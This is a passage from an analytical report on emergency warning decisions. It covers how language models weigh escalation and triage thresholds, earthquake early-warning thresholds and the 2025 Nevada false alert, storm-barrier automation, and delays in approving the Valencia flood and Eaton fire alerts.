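| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost ratio stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
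| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither measure alone helped Qwen3.5-9B much. Reasoning made its predictions more accurate, but the model also escalated less often and so implemented too many of its predictions. With both measures, it still made the wrong choice in about one case in five.

Training worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B further on worked examples. Each example showed how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result is above 1. The trained model chose correctly in almost every test, including 100 per cent of those about films, which its training had not covered. Without the hint, it chose correctly in only about 84 per cent of tests about hotels and loans. It still did the arithmetic correctly but made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75 and 85 per cent. At the 4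 to 1 cost ratio, where the right choice depends on whether accuracy is above 75 per cent, it was correct in only 48 to 68 per cent of cases.

That result limits how useful such training can be in emergencies. The hint is a reliable accuracy figure for the same kind of case, which a flood agency with a handful of past floods does not have. The tasks were all yes-or-no predictions with known, fixed costs, and none was an emergency. The researchers also gave six of the models moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, and the models escalated between 68 and 100 per cent of them. The researchers interpret this as suitable caution about questions with no correct answer. But the models that escalated nearly all the dilemmas also had high thresholds on ordinary tasks, so the result is weak evidence that they recognise a conflict of values.

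*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on written descriptions of patients, some of whom needed an emergency department. Sending a patient there resembles escalation because it passes the case to a doctor, although the model is judging the patient's danger and not its own reliability. The study covered GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and three smaller models, each at three levels of reasoning. The researchers asked each model in separate queries for the probability of an emergency and for a recommendation, then used the two answers to calculate how it weighed a missed emergency against an unnecessary referral.

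When the larger models were not told how to weigh missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals, they caught 94 to 100 per cent of the true emergencies and sent 12 to 28 per cent of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. In an earlier study of the same cases, ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that ran on a small GPT-5 model, caught only 48 per cent, with unnecessary referrals of about 10 per cent. Yamin and colleagues found that all the models were good at ranking patients by danger, and they attribute much of the gap to how the models weighed the two errors without instruction. They could not reproduce the service's exact set-up, and the small model's threshold for referral does not explain all the emergencies it missed.

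The researchers then told the models the costs in plain language, for example that missing an emergency is ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral, which makes the correct threshold 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. GPT-5.4 followed such instructions closely even with minimal reasoning, as did the DeepSeek models when they could reason. The Claude models adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios, and the smallest models without reasoning barely adjusted. Stating the costs worked better here than it did for Qwen3.5-9B, but an agency cannot assume that a model will apply the ratio it was given.

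The decision remains difficult in longer conversations. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) tested ten models on 1,200 scenarios each, with a panel of language models as judges. The four best models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. Triage, or judging how urgently a patient needs care, was their weakest skill, and they did it adequately in only 76 to 88 per cent of conversations. The worst of the ten models did so in 32 per cent.

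Yamin and colleagues argue that if nobody has specified how to weigh the two errors, a system should ask, or apply a safe default and disclose it. They also suggest setting the threshold outside the model. Local experts review a modest sample of cases and choose a cost ratio for the two errors, and the organisation then finds the probability threshold that gives the lowest cost at that ratio. This works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, provided that it ranks the cases correctly and its behaviour stays stable. A county could set its threshold this way using a few hundred past alarms that hydrologists have reviewed. It would have to reset the threshold whenever its supplier changed the model, because the same probability from a new model may mean a different risk.

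## Automatic warnings with no time for human approval

Every deferral rule assumes that a person can answer while there is still time to act. Earthquake alerts leave no time for that. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) contrasts them with most other public warnings, which scientists and emergency managers work out together. People still make an important decision beforehand, when they set how strong the predicted shaking must be for phones to sound an alert.

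### From the first waves to the phone

An earthquake sends out fast P-waves, which travel at about 6 kilometres per second and usually do little harm, and slower S-waves, which carry the strong shaking. Sensors near the epicentre detect the P-waves, and an electronic message can then reach more distant towns before the S-waves do.

The US system, ShakeAlert, covers California, Oregon and Washington. The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs it with universities and other partners. *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that went live in March 2024. About 1,400 seismic stations send their readings to four processing centres. Once four or more stations detect P-waves, a program called EPIC estimates where the earthquake started and how large it is. Where stations are dense, the first estimate is ready four to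 six seconds after the earthquake begins. EPIC uses at most the first four or five seconds of data from each station, which is too little to measure a very large earthquake, so other programs take over as the rupture grows.

The system then converts magnitude and distance into predicted shaking on the Modified Mercalli Intensity scale, where 3 is weak, 4 light, 5 moderate, 6 strong, 7 very strong and 8 severe. If magnitude and predicted shaking exceed set minimums, it publishes a message. Phone services apply their own thresholds to that message, within limits that USGS sets. The table gives the main thresholds. Those for iPhones come from the *California Earthquake Early Warning Business Plan Update* (2026) by the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and the rest come from McGuire and colleagues.

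| Channel | Minimum magnitude | Minimum predicted shaking |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless Emergency Alerts, government messages that need no app | 5.0 | 4 |
| MyShake, a free app | 4.5 | 3 |
| Android phones, silent notice | 4.5 | 3 |
| Android phones, loud alarm | 4.5 | 5 |
| iPhones, for users who switch the alerts on | 5.0 | 4 |

Delivering the warning takes additional time. A message over the internet can arrive in under a second, and MyShake takes two to five seconds. Wireless Emergency Alerts took between four seconds and tens of seconds in a 2019 test and often arrived after the shaking had started, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* (2025). People need another 5 to 15 seconds to drop, take cover and hold on. In a town 30 kilometres from the epicentre, detection, delivery and taking cover would have to fit into about nine seconds.

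The first estimates of an earthquake are also the least accurate, so ShakeAlert limits alerts to places within 100 kilometres during the first five seconds and sends them farther only when the estimate has had time to improve. McGuire and colleagues call this the Alert Pause. In May 2023 the first estimate for an earthquake at Prattville, California, was magnitude 6.4. Five seconds later it was 5.5, and the pause had kept an unnecessary wireless alert from reaching Sacramento.

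### Why a perfect system still misses earthquakes

Minson and colleagues asked how accurate warnings could be if a system knew an earthquake's final size and position the moment it began. Even then, the system could predict only the median shaking at a given place. Earthquakes of the same magnitude and distance shake the same building differently, and roughly two-thirds of measurements fall between half and twice the prediction.

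The researchers measured shaking as a percentage of g, the acceleration of gravity. Suppose a factory's machines suffer damage when shaking exceeds 20 per cent of g. If the system predicts 10 per cent of g, there is still a 16 per cent chance that the actual shaking will exceed 20 per cent of g. If it predicts 5 per cent of g, the chance is about 2 per cent.

They then simulated 10 million earthquakes at random locations across California, with an alert whenever the predicted shaking exceeded the damage level. With that level set at 20 per cent of g, 63 per cent of the outcomes were missed alerts, 25 per cent were correct alerts and 12 per cent were false alerts. These shares exclude the huge number of earthquakes that correctly triggered no alert. Simulations of the known faults around San Francisco, Los Angeles, Sacramento and Bakersfield gave similar proportions.

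Missed alerts are the most common error because small earthquakes outnumber large ones. Earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, but the shaking only halves. Many earthquakes are therefore predicted to cause shaking just below the damage level, and some of them shake far harder than predicted.

The remedy is to alert at much weaker predicted shaking and accept more false alarms. How far to go depends on r, the cost of the damage that a warning could prevent divided by the cost of acting on it, which is L/C in the terms of the cost-loss rule. Let h be the share of damaging earthquakes that the alerts catch and q the share of alerts that prove right. Catching one damaging earthquake takes 1/q alerts on average, and acting on each costs 1/r of the damage. The researchers' formula for the share of preventable losses that a warning system saves then reduces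 to

saving = h × (1 − 1/(q × r))

The table covers users who suffer damage when shaking exceeds 20 per cent of g. The ratio is the loss from damage divided by the loss from taking protective action. A ratio of 100 could describe someone who only has to get under a desk. In the researchers' example, a printer who loses $1,000 if the presses jam and $200 by stopping them has a ratio of 5.

| Alert when predicted shaking exceeds | Chance of damage at that point | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that prove false | Saving if r = 100 | Saving if r = 5 |
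|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48.6% of g | 90% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| 20% of g | 50% | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% |
| 8.2% of g | 10% | 73% | 70% | 71% | 24% |
| 6.4% of g | 5% | about 84% | 79% | 80% | about 4% |

A person taking cover under a table benefits most from the setting at which four in five alerts are false. That setting is nearly worthless for the printer, which does better with alerts at 8.2 per cent of g. No single threshold suits both, which is a good reason to let phone services, railways and factories choose their own. For some users, alerts may not be worthwhile at any threshold. Minson and colleagues cite a cost of more than $250 million for an emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, and doubt that earthquake alerts are a good basis for deciding on one.

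Their figures are an upper limit because a real system also misjudges magnitude and location, and it can miss an earthquake or mistake something else for one.

### How low to set the alert level

Saunders, Minson and Baltay Sundstrom (2022), in *How low should we alert?*, tested lower alert thresholds against 143 past earthquakes of magnitude 5.0 to 7.3. If a system aims to warn everyone who will feel intensity 5 but alerts only where it predicts intensity 5, the alert area is too small even when the magnitude is right. A lower threshold enlarges the area and sends "precautionary alerts" to people who feel weaker shaking. Their best thresholds reached as many of the intended recipients as possible while keeping most of the extra alerts to places where people would probably feel something. These thresholds also gave the longest warnings, because predicted shaking reaches a low threshold sooner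 as the estimated magnitude grows.

Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, ran the California version of EPIC, unchanged, on Turkish station recordings of the two earthquakes that struck southern Türkiye on 6 February 2023. They added realistic delivery delays, using a model built from MyShake's records. EPIC produced its first alert 4.6 seconds after the magnitude 7.8 earthquake began. Its magnitude estimate never exceeded 6.7, because it had only seconds of data from each station while the rupture ran for more than 300 kilometres.

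With an alert threshold of intensity 3 or 4, this underestimate did little harm. Almost everyone who experienced very strong shaking or worse received an alert, and Antakya, where the intensity exceeded 9, had about 35 seconds of warning. With a threshold of 5, Antakya received no alert, and neither did 52 per cent of the people who experienced intensity 7. Gaziantep, a city of two million close to the epicentre, had about five seconds of warning at every threshold. Lowering the threshold could not help there, because the speed of detection and delivery limited the warning time.

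The magnitude 7.5 earthquake nine hours later began where stations were sparser, and EPIC took 10.4 seconds to issue an alert. About 30 per cent of the alerts to people who experienced severe shaking arrived after the S-waves. More stations would have given those people more warning time than any change to the alert threshold.

The replay makes intensity 5 look worse than it would be in California, where EPIC works alongside other programs. One of these, which tracks the length of the rupture, gave Antakya 20 seconds of warning at intensity 5 in a separate replay. Marcou and colleagues conclude that MyShake could raise its alert level from intensity 3 to 4 without dropping alerts for anyone who experiences damaging shaking in a large earthquake. McGuire and colleagues similarly think the minimum magnitude could rise to about 5.5.

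Both changes would spare people many alerts. In April 2025 a magnitude 5.2 earthquake near Julian, California, set off 6.8 million Android alerts and about 693,000 MyShake alerts but did little or no damage. However, people also complain when they aren't warned. After the magnitude 7.1 Ridgecrest earthquake in 2019, Los Angeles residents who had felt light shaking but received no alert were dissatisfied, and the alert thresholds were lowered. Frequent alerts may make people less responsive, but for earthquakes it is still unclear by how much.

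### The Nevada earthquake that never happened

On the morning of 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert published a warning of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake about 23 kilometres east of Carson City, Nevada, but there was no earthquake. The automatic record (ShakeAlert, 2025) puts the first message at 8:07 am local time, although USGS posts gave 8:06. The warning predicted moderate shaking in Carson City within about seven seconds, light shaking in Reno within 12 and weak shaking in Sacramento. The magnitude estimate stayed at 5.9 from the first message to the last, which still used only five stations.

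The alert went out through Wireless Emergency Alerts, MyShake and phones' operating systems. Phones buzzed in the San Francisco Bay Area, some 180 miles (290 kilometres) away, according to KSL's *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error*. Most of the distant alarms probably came from apps, since wireless alerts go only where the system predicts at least light shaking. But Lin reported in *ShakeAlert sends false alarm about magnitude 5.9 earthquake in California, Nevada* that both kinds of alert sounded across the region. The television station KTVU reported the earthquake as real.

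The first explanations of the false alert were wrong or incomplete. Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, told KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’* that at least four stations had detected ground motion. Almost six weeks later, USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) reported, based on preliminary analysis, that three of the five stations had produced false readings because of malfunctioning communications between Reno and the processing centres. A fourth had a faulty seismometer, and the fifth, in a town, had picked up local noise. Such noise is common but rarely strong enough to matter.

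ShakeAlert has safeguards against such signals. According to ShakeAlert's description of its algorithms, EPIC declares an earthquake only after P-waves reach four or more stations and 40 per cent of the stations nearby. USGS acknowledged that the controls "proved insufficient in this case" but did not name the ones that failed. *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) quoted preliminary findings that a faulty power system at one Nevada station had contributed. Angie Lux, a scientist at the Berkeley Seismology Lab, told Graff that this station had disrupted data transmission and that the system should have discarded the bad data.

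A four-station rule gives strong protection only if the stations fail independently. Suppose, using invented figures, that each station has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a false reading at any given moment. The chance of four independent false readings is then one in a trillion. If three of the stations depend on one link that fails just as often, the chance rises to about one in a million. In Nevada, five stations had only three separate faults among them, so a rule that counted stations on a shared link as one would not have reached four.

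The software also has to recognise bad signals without a technician's help, because some of California's more than a thousand stations are faulty at any given time. Cal OES reports that about 30 per cent of the stations need maintenance each month, from software updates to replacing severed cables.

Accounts differ on when the alert was cancelled. Graff wrote that USGS removed the earthquake from its website moments later. Fang (2025) wrote in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada* that the agency cancelled the alert after several minutes. FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* reported that the cancellation came roughly an hour later. These times may refer to different steps, since deleting a report is quicker than telling everyone who received it. Whichever time is right, people had already taken cover or decided not to.

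Software could have withdrawn the alert much sooner. P-waves from a real earthquake would have reached stations 60 kilometres away in ten seconds and 120 kilometres away in twenty. When those stations detected nothing, that was strong evidence that there had been no earthquake. The Bay Area had even more time, because S-waves would have taken about 80 seconds to get there. The Alert Pause delayed distant alerts by five seconds, but it did not require more stations to confirm the earthquake before sending them. A rule that required more stations for every extra 50 kilometres would shorten the long warning for distant towns by a few seconds and would not delay alerts near the epicentre.

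Officials called the Nevada alert the first of its kind. MyShake counted more than 170 real alerts since 2019. *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system* (Lux, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that 94 of the 95 events that the system put at magnitude 4.5 or above by September 2023 were real earthquakes. The other event may never have reached the public as an alert, which would make this finding consistent with the officials' claim. Marty's *CEEWS*, a presentation on California's alerts up to August 2024, counted 106 true alerts, 8 missed earthquakes and 3 false alerts, all for real earthquakes that the system had badly mislocated. By that count, the system had missed earthquakes more often than it had raised false alarms before Nevada, even with its low thresholds.

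On 10 December, five members of Congress asked the director of USGS why several stations had reported shaking when there was none, and what safeguards check unusual readings before an alert goes out (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). They also asked how the agency was working with state and local emergency managers, and which criteria determine who gets an alert. The January explanation answers the first question and part of the second. Governor Gavin Newsom linked the error to the Trump administration's cuts at federal agencies, while the Interior Department, which oversees USGS, called the cause purely technical. The faults that USGS listed do not settle this disagreement, because a cut in maintenance staff would also show up as faulty equipment.

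Operators temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations after the false alert. That is a crude fix, because the stations also detect real earthquakes that threaten California, and the University of Nevada, Reno's *Nevada Seismological Laboratory and US Geological Survey planning ShakeAlert earthquake warning program* describes plans to extend alerts to Nevada itself. In January USGS said it was changing how the software recognises false triggers, but it does not appear to have announced that the work is complete. In March 2026 its automated system listed several more false earthquakes, of magnitude 3.2 to 3.8, according to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026). They were below the thresholds for phone alarms. In June more than a million people received an alert for a real magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Mendocino County, according to CBS News' *Northern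 California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people* (2026).

### Storm barriers in the Netherlands and Venice

Some agencies automate decisions that people would have hours to make. The Maeslant barrier, a pair of floating gates, can seal the 360-metre-wide shipping channel to Rotterdam against a storm surge. A program called BOS forecasts water levels and decides whether to close the gates. The threshold is a forecast of 3.00 metres above the Dutch sea-level datum at Rotterdam, according to 360Cities, a site of panoramic photographs. To close the barrier, BOS signals a separate control system, which floats the gates into the channel and sinks them.

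The Dutch chose software because they doubted that people would be reliable enough. CGI, the company that built BOS, says the ministry considered a computer safer because a person errs once in every 1,000 decisions. CGI has an interest in this argument, and no single figure can describe every kind of decision. But an earlier official requirement allowed the barrier to fail at most once in 1,000 closures, so human error at that rate would have used up the whole allowance, leaving none for equipment failures.

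The argument is weaker today. Adviescollege ICT-toetsing (2023), which reviews Dutch government IT projects, gives the legal limit as one failure in 100 closures for the Maeslant barrier and one in 10 for the nearby Hartel barrier. BOS operates both barriers, which together protect more than two million people. A person who made one error in 1,000 decisions would account for only a tenth of the failures allowed at the Maeslant barrier.

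Software has to meet the same standard. Rijkswaterstaat's *Maeslant Barrier*, a page by the agency that runs the barrier, explains that the agency calculates the risk of the barrier not closing and schedules tests and repairs accordingly. Beers et al. (2025) examined how far mathematical modelling could verify the software that controls the gates. Rijkswaterstaat's *Marktconsultatiedocument* (2025), a document for possible suppliers, states that this control system no longer meets the reliability requirements and that the agency wants to replace it before 2030. In a later presentation, Rijkswaterstaat (2025) acknowledged that attempts to build a successor had so far failed. A separate system decides whether to close the gates, but a correct decision to close them does not help if the control system fails to move them.

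The barrier also still has human staff. During one storm closure, hydrologists, technicians and a decision-making team stayed on site around the clock. They have time to watch for errors that the program cannot detect. A closure also stops ships from using the channel, so an unnecessary one disrupts the port, although the gates can reopen once the water falls.

The Dutch gave people the main role in closing the storm surge barrier on the Oosterschelde, an estuary farther south. Rijkswaterstaat's *Het beslissysteem van de stormvloedkering Oosterschelde* (1986) describes a team that decides when to close the barrier, with a computer that advises the team and checks its orders. If the team fails and the water rises too high, an emergency system closes the barrier automatically. Its commands bypass the computer that carries out the team's orders, so one broken computer cannot disable both ways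 of closing the barrier.

Venice also leaves the decision to people. Officials raise the gates of its MOSE barrier, which separates the lagoon from the sea, when the forecast tide reaches a set level. On 8 December 2020 the forecast stayed below the 130 centimetres then in force, so the gates stayed down, and a tide of about 138 centimetres flooded the city. Software with the same forecast and threshold would have made the same mistake. The remedy is to set the threshold well below the level that does the damage, as Minson and colleagues recommend for earthquakes, but in Venice this means closing the gates more often and delaying more ships.

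### When full automation is defensible

The case for full automation is strongest when there is too little time for a useful review. Suppose a city has twelve seconds of warning left, the alert reflects a 10 per cent chance of damaging shaking, and damage costs 100 times as much as taking cover. A perfect reviewer who cancelled every false alert would save, on average, 0.9 times the cost of taking cover. If the value of the warning falls evenly to zero over the twelve seconds, reviewing the alert loses 0.83 times that cost per second. The review is therefore worthwhile only if it takes about one second or less, which is not long enough to read the message.

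The action should also cause little disruption and be easy to undo. Taking cover interrupts people for a few seconds, and a fire station that opens its doors on an alert, as some in California do, can close them again. An emergency reactor shutdown does not meet this standard, and neither does evacuating 4,000 people at night, even if software could order the evacuation faster than the duty officer. Where one alert triggers several actions, an agency can automate the less disruptive ones and leave the others to a person.

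Someone must test the threshold before an emergency. Replays of past earthquakes show how many people a setting would have warned, and simulations cover earthquakes too rare to have left records. Neither would have exposed the error in Nevada, because both use signals from real or realistic earthquakes. Testers also have to check how the software handles dead links, broken sensors and construction noise, several at a time. They must repeat the tests whenever the programs or the network change, and the people who chose the threshold should see the results.

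Finally, the system must be able to cancel a false alert quickly, through the same channels that carried it. Cancellation stops broadcasters from repeating the error and lets railways restart trains. Cancellation should not depend on an official noticing the mistake. In Nevada, the evidence against the earthquake was available within about twenty seconds, but the public correction took at least several minutes.

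The Maeslant barrier does not meet the first of these conditions, since a storm surge leaves time for people to check a forecast. Its automation must instead be justified by showing that people would fail more often than the law allows, which requires evidence about the people who would make the decision. Where such evidence is missing, it is safer to use the Oosterschelde arrangement, in which officials decide while there is time and an independent system acts if they have not acted.

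## Warnings that wait for an official's approval

Earthquake networks alert the public automatically because there is no time for a person to approve each alert. Most flood and wildfire warnings still need a person's approval, even though the software can reach every phone in a region within seconds. Records from disasters in Valencia, Los Angeles County and Kerr County, Texas, show how long approval took and what the people involved were doing in the meantime.

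After a forecast, a warning that needs an official's approval usually passes through four people before it reaches the public. One person proposes it, a drafter writes the text and marks the area on a map, an official approves both, and an operator sends the message.

Often one office has the power to decide that people should leave and another has the power to send the alert. *Implementing After Action Report Recommendations*, by the chief executive of Los Angeles County (Nicchitta, 2025), lists issuing public alerts among the legal powers of the county's emergency office. During a fire, however, commanders from the fire and sheriff's departments tell that office which zones to warn. In Texas, a mayor or a county judge, the elected head of county government, can order an evacuation. In Spain, disaster response is mainly a regional duty (AFP, *Spanish judge moves to try ex-govt leader over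 deadly 2024 floods*, 2026), so national officials who wanted an alert in Valencia had to ask the region to send it.

### Valencia, 29 October 2024

On that day a year's worth of rain fell in a few hours, and floods killed about 230 people in Valencia province. The national weather agency had a red alert in force from 7:36 am. The regional government could send a message to every phone in a chosen area through the ES-Alert system, but it didn't send one until 8:11 pm.

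Most of the times in the table come from witnesses' testimony to Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, the judge leading the criminal investigation, as reported in Ara's *The head of 112 admits that the Spanish government had already considered*. Ara's *A senior Emergency Services official claims* (2025) is the source for the repeated proposal at 17:38, and RTVE's *La jueza de la dana pide al Tribunal Superior de Justicia valenciano* (2026) describes the recording from about 19:00. The entry for 19:45 is the position of the minister's defence, as reported in Diari València's *Salomé Pradas admits writing Es-Alert notes*.

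| Time | Event | Minutes since the first proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 17:15 | Jorge Suárez, the region's deputy director of emergencies, proposes an alert for the Utiel-Requena area, because the Forata reservoir may overflow | 0 |
| 17:38 | Suárez proposes it again | 23 |
| 18:00 | The Poyo ravine, in a different catchment, begins to overflow | 45 |
| 18:36 | Officials decide to send an alert about the reservoir | 81 |
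| 18:43 | The river authority emails a warning about the ravine, and nobody passes it on | 88 |
| About 19:00 | Salomé Pradas, the regional minister for justice and the interior, asks for contact details to go into the text | 105 |
| About 19:45 | Both texts are settled, according to Pradas's defence | 150 |
| 20:11 | The first alert goes out and tells people to avoid travel | 176 |
| 20:57 | A second alert tells people to stay at home and in higher places | 222 |

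The first alert took almost three hours. Officials took 81 minutes to get from a proposal to a decision, about 69 to settle the texts and the area, and about 26 to send the message.

Witnesses explain the first two intervals differently. Suárez told the judge that Pradas and José Miguel Basset, then head of the provincial fire service, had stopped the alert at about 6 pm. Pradas denies causing the delay. According to Ara's *A technician, regarding the DANA alert*, a technician who helped prepare the message testified that Pradas had ordered that nothing go out until she authorised it. Pradas had said that the technicians were responsible for the message. Ballester (2026) reports in *La causa de la dana estrecha el cerco sobre Mazón* that the judge considers that video from the coordination centre disproves this, because it shows Pradas giving instructions on the text and asking to see the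 next message before it went out.

Other witnesses attributed more of the delay to arguments inside the room. Officials first planned to confine people to their homes and then to evacuate them. Two witnesses said that Pradas doubted whether confinement was legal. According to Ballester, Suárez testified that the delay came from the debate over confinement and from replacing words that seemed too Catalan, a sensitive matter in a region with two official languages. Rallo (2025) also describes changes to words and accents in the Spanish and Valencian versions. Ara's *An advisor to Pradas says the alert was sent late* reports that a man who filmed social media videos for Pradas blamed a long discussion between Suárez and Basset. He said that the minister was meanwhile trying to reach the regional president, Carlos Mazón, who was at a lunch that lasted nearly four hours.

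These accounts come from people with reasons to protect themselves or a former employer, and several of them could be true at once. The recording from about 19:00 is better evidence, although it captures only moments. It shows that Pradas took part in the drafting, but others were still arguing over the text and the area, so it can't establish how many of the 176 minutes were spent waiting for her approval.

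### What an earlier signature would have changed

If Pradas had approved the first proposal at once, the alert would have reached the Utiel-Requena area, upstream on the Magro river, where officials feared for the reservoir, but not Paiporta or Catarroja, which the Poyo ravine flooded. Officials at the coordination centre did not know the ravine was flooding until after 7 pm, when the first images arrived and mayors began to phone. They then held back the message about the reservoir because it had to cover a much larger area.

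The river authority was already publishing the ravine's flow readings online in real time and sending automatic emails to the emergency services. Between 5 and 6 pm alone, the region's emergency number received 2,438 calls, about 40 a minute. Technicians were overwhelmed and did not tell their superiors that the ravine had overflowed. A technician told the judge that nobody had the job of watching the ravines, and that staff had received no order to open the flow monitoring system.

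If someone had read the 18:43 email immediately and the alert had still taken 26 minutes to send, phones in the flooded towns could have sounded by about 19:10, an hour earlier than they did. An email that needs no reply is a weak form of escalation because the sender cannot tell whether anyone has read it, and on a busy evening it arrives among hundreds of others. An alarm that calls the next person if nobody acknowledges it within a few minutes would have been harder to miss.

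In a court order of February 2025, Judge Ruiz Tobarra called the alert notably late and wrong in its content, since many victims died at home, in garages or on the street. La Marea's *La jueza de la dana* (2025) reports her view that the deaths, unlike the material damage, were avoidable. *La jueza de la dana dice que faltaron "alertas y comunicaciones precisas"* (Marco, 2026) reports that in November 2026 she added that confinement was the wrong measure for ground floors and garages. If that is right, an order to stay at home, sent at 6 pm without any mention of upper floors, could have kept some people in danger. The officials who argued over confinement were debating a real question, but they could have resolved it by telling people to go upstairs.

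### Who is liable in Valencia

In a brief of September 2026, Mazón's lawyer told the judge that the acts or omissions of the people under investigation had not caused the deaths, as Ara's *Mazón dismisses that there was a relationship* (2026) reports. The brief adds that Mazón gave no instruction about the alert and ordered nobody to stop it, and that officials had the two messages in writing by 19:45. It argues that any criminal responsibility would fall to Pradas. Pradas's defence says that Suárez left the coordination centre at about 19:45 with the notes he needed to send both alerts, so the last 26 minutes of the delay were outside Pradas's control.

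The argument about causation is strongest for the minutes just before 20:11, because Ara reports that most victims had already drowned by then. An alert at 20:00 would have saved few of them. The same fact counts against the defence if we ask what an alert at 18:45 or 19:10 would have done, so much depends on when a competent official should have known about the ravine. In October 2026 the judge wrote that deaths in La Torre, a district on the southern edge of Valencia city, could have been avoided, and that an alert telling people to go to upper floors might have saved lives. *La jueza de la DANA señala a Pradas y Argüeso* (Barrionuevo, 2026) reports that the judge saw clear signs of negligence. These are an investigating judge's findings, and no trial has tested them.

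Spanish criminal law punishes a failure to act only if the person was a guarantor, meaning someone with a legal duty to prevent the harm. This test has determined who remains under investigation. In February 2026 Ruiz Tobarra asked the region's high court to investigate Mazón, alleging absolute negligence. The court's five judges refused on 16 March. They found no solid and objective basis for a case because Mazón was not a guarantor in the emergency and had no part in sending the alert, according to La Voz de Galicia's *El TSJ valenciano rechaza investigar a Mazón* (2026). Prosecutors had taken the same view. In November the judge declined to investigate the mayors of the flooded towns for a similar reason, according to Marco's *La jueza de la dana investiga la reunión fallida* (2026).

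The investigation continues against Pradas and Emilio Argüeso, who was the minister's second-in-command. By late October 2026 the file filled 71 volumes and held 690 statements, and several lawyers doubted that the judge could close it before April 2027, according to *La macrocausa por la DANA en Valencia alcanza 71 tomos* (Pellicer Terol, 2026). Parliament is holding its own inquiry and has questioned Pradas (Congreso de los Diputados, 2025). When Suárez appeared, one member insisted that technical staff only advise and that politicians must decide (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026).

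The guarantor rule sensibly makes the holder of a formal power responsible for using it. But it may also encourage senior politicians to stay out of the coordination centre, since doing so carries less legal risk than going in and editing the alert, as a minister might. An official who does hold the power has a reason to seek protection from lawyers or superiors before signing. Nobody has testified that fear of prosecution delayed the Valencia alert, although the doubts about the legality of confinement suggest that officials were thinking about their own authority as well as the flood.

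### The Eaton fire, January 2025

The Eaton fire began on the evening of 7 January 2025 near Altadena, a community north-east of central Los Angeles. It killed 19 people, all but one of them west of Lake Avenue, which planners had used as a boundary between evacuation zones. The first evacuation message for the area west of the avenue went out at 3:25 the next morning.

County supervisors commissioned a review from McChrystal Group, a consulting firm, and Los Angeles County published a summary of the review's account of that night. Firefighters in Altadena recalled suggesting a little before midnight, about three and a half hours before the alert, that commanders order evacuations along the foothills as far west as La Cañada. The commanders did not recall this. PBS SoCal's *After-action report finds outdated, unclear and contradictory alerts hampered Eaton Fire evacuations* highlighted the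 gap between the reported suggestion and the alert when the review appeared in September 2025.

Text messages that surfaced later weakened that account. According to McChrystal Group's *Amendment to After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026), the call took place at 11:23 pm, and field staff followed it with texts at 11:30 and 11:32. These asked for evacuations in only two zones and did not mention Altadena or La Cañada. Los Angeles County Fire Department's *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026) says that both zones were in Sierra Madre, a town to the east, and had been under orders since 11:08 pm. Someone may still have mentioned Altadena during the call, but the only evidence for the gap of three and a half hours is what people remember.

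The records are firmer from 2:18 am, when firefighters reported by radio that the fire appeared to be moving west along the foothills. Commanders began to consider more areas. At about 3:00 they told the emergency office to send orders and warnings, and the office sent them at 3:25. The decision therefore took about 42 minutes, and getting it onto people's phones took another 25. In Valencia that last step took 26 minutes, if the defence's time is right. The county with the failing levee has only twenty minutes to act, so a delay that long would be too much even if its duty officer decided instantly.

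In Los Angeles County, commanders passed evacuation zones to the emergency office's staff, who wrote and sent the alerts from the operations centre. According to WBHM's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources*, McChrystal Group's review attributed late evacuation warnings to a lack of resources and outdated policies for sending alerts. FireRescue1 reported from public records that one person was sending the alerts for three fires that night. But unnamed county officials told the Los Angeles Times that the emergency office sent the order for west Altadena soon after receiving it. If so, most of the delay was with the fire and sheriff's commanders.

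McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) found no single point of failure but called the county's policies "unclear and contradictory" on who had authority over evacuation warnings and orders. The Los Angeles Times' *Key questions not answered in wildfire inquiry* (2025) reported that three agencies shared the duty and none had accepted responsibility for the errors. The emergency office had 37 staff for a county of about ten million people, and the sheriff's department had more than 900 vacancies.

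A later review by Citygate Associates, another consulting firm, was more favourable. The fire department commissioned it and published it in May 2026. Citygate found no misconduct and no delay in the decisions about west Altadena. High winds had grounded all aircraft at 6:45 pm, so commanders could not see where the fire was going. Citygate concluded that they issued orders ahead of the fire front and acted immediately after the radio report. The front crossed Lake Avenue at around 5:13 am, 108 minutes after the alert.

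Altadena for Accountability, a local group, called the report "deflection without accountability", according to *Report finds no failures in Altadena fire evacuations* (2026). Zaire Calvin, whose sister died in the fire, told LAist that the report felt like another slap in the face (*New report on Eaton Fire evacuation alerts finds ‘no failure’ by officials*). Calvin had wanted details of any mistakes and thought the report blamed the conditions instead.

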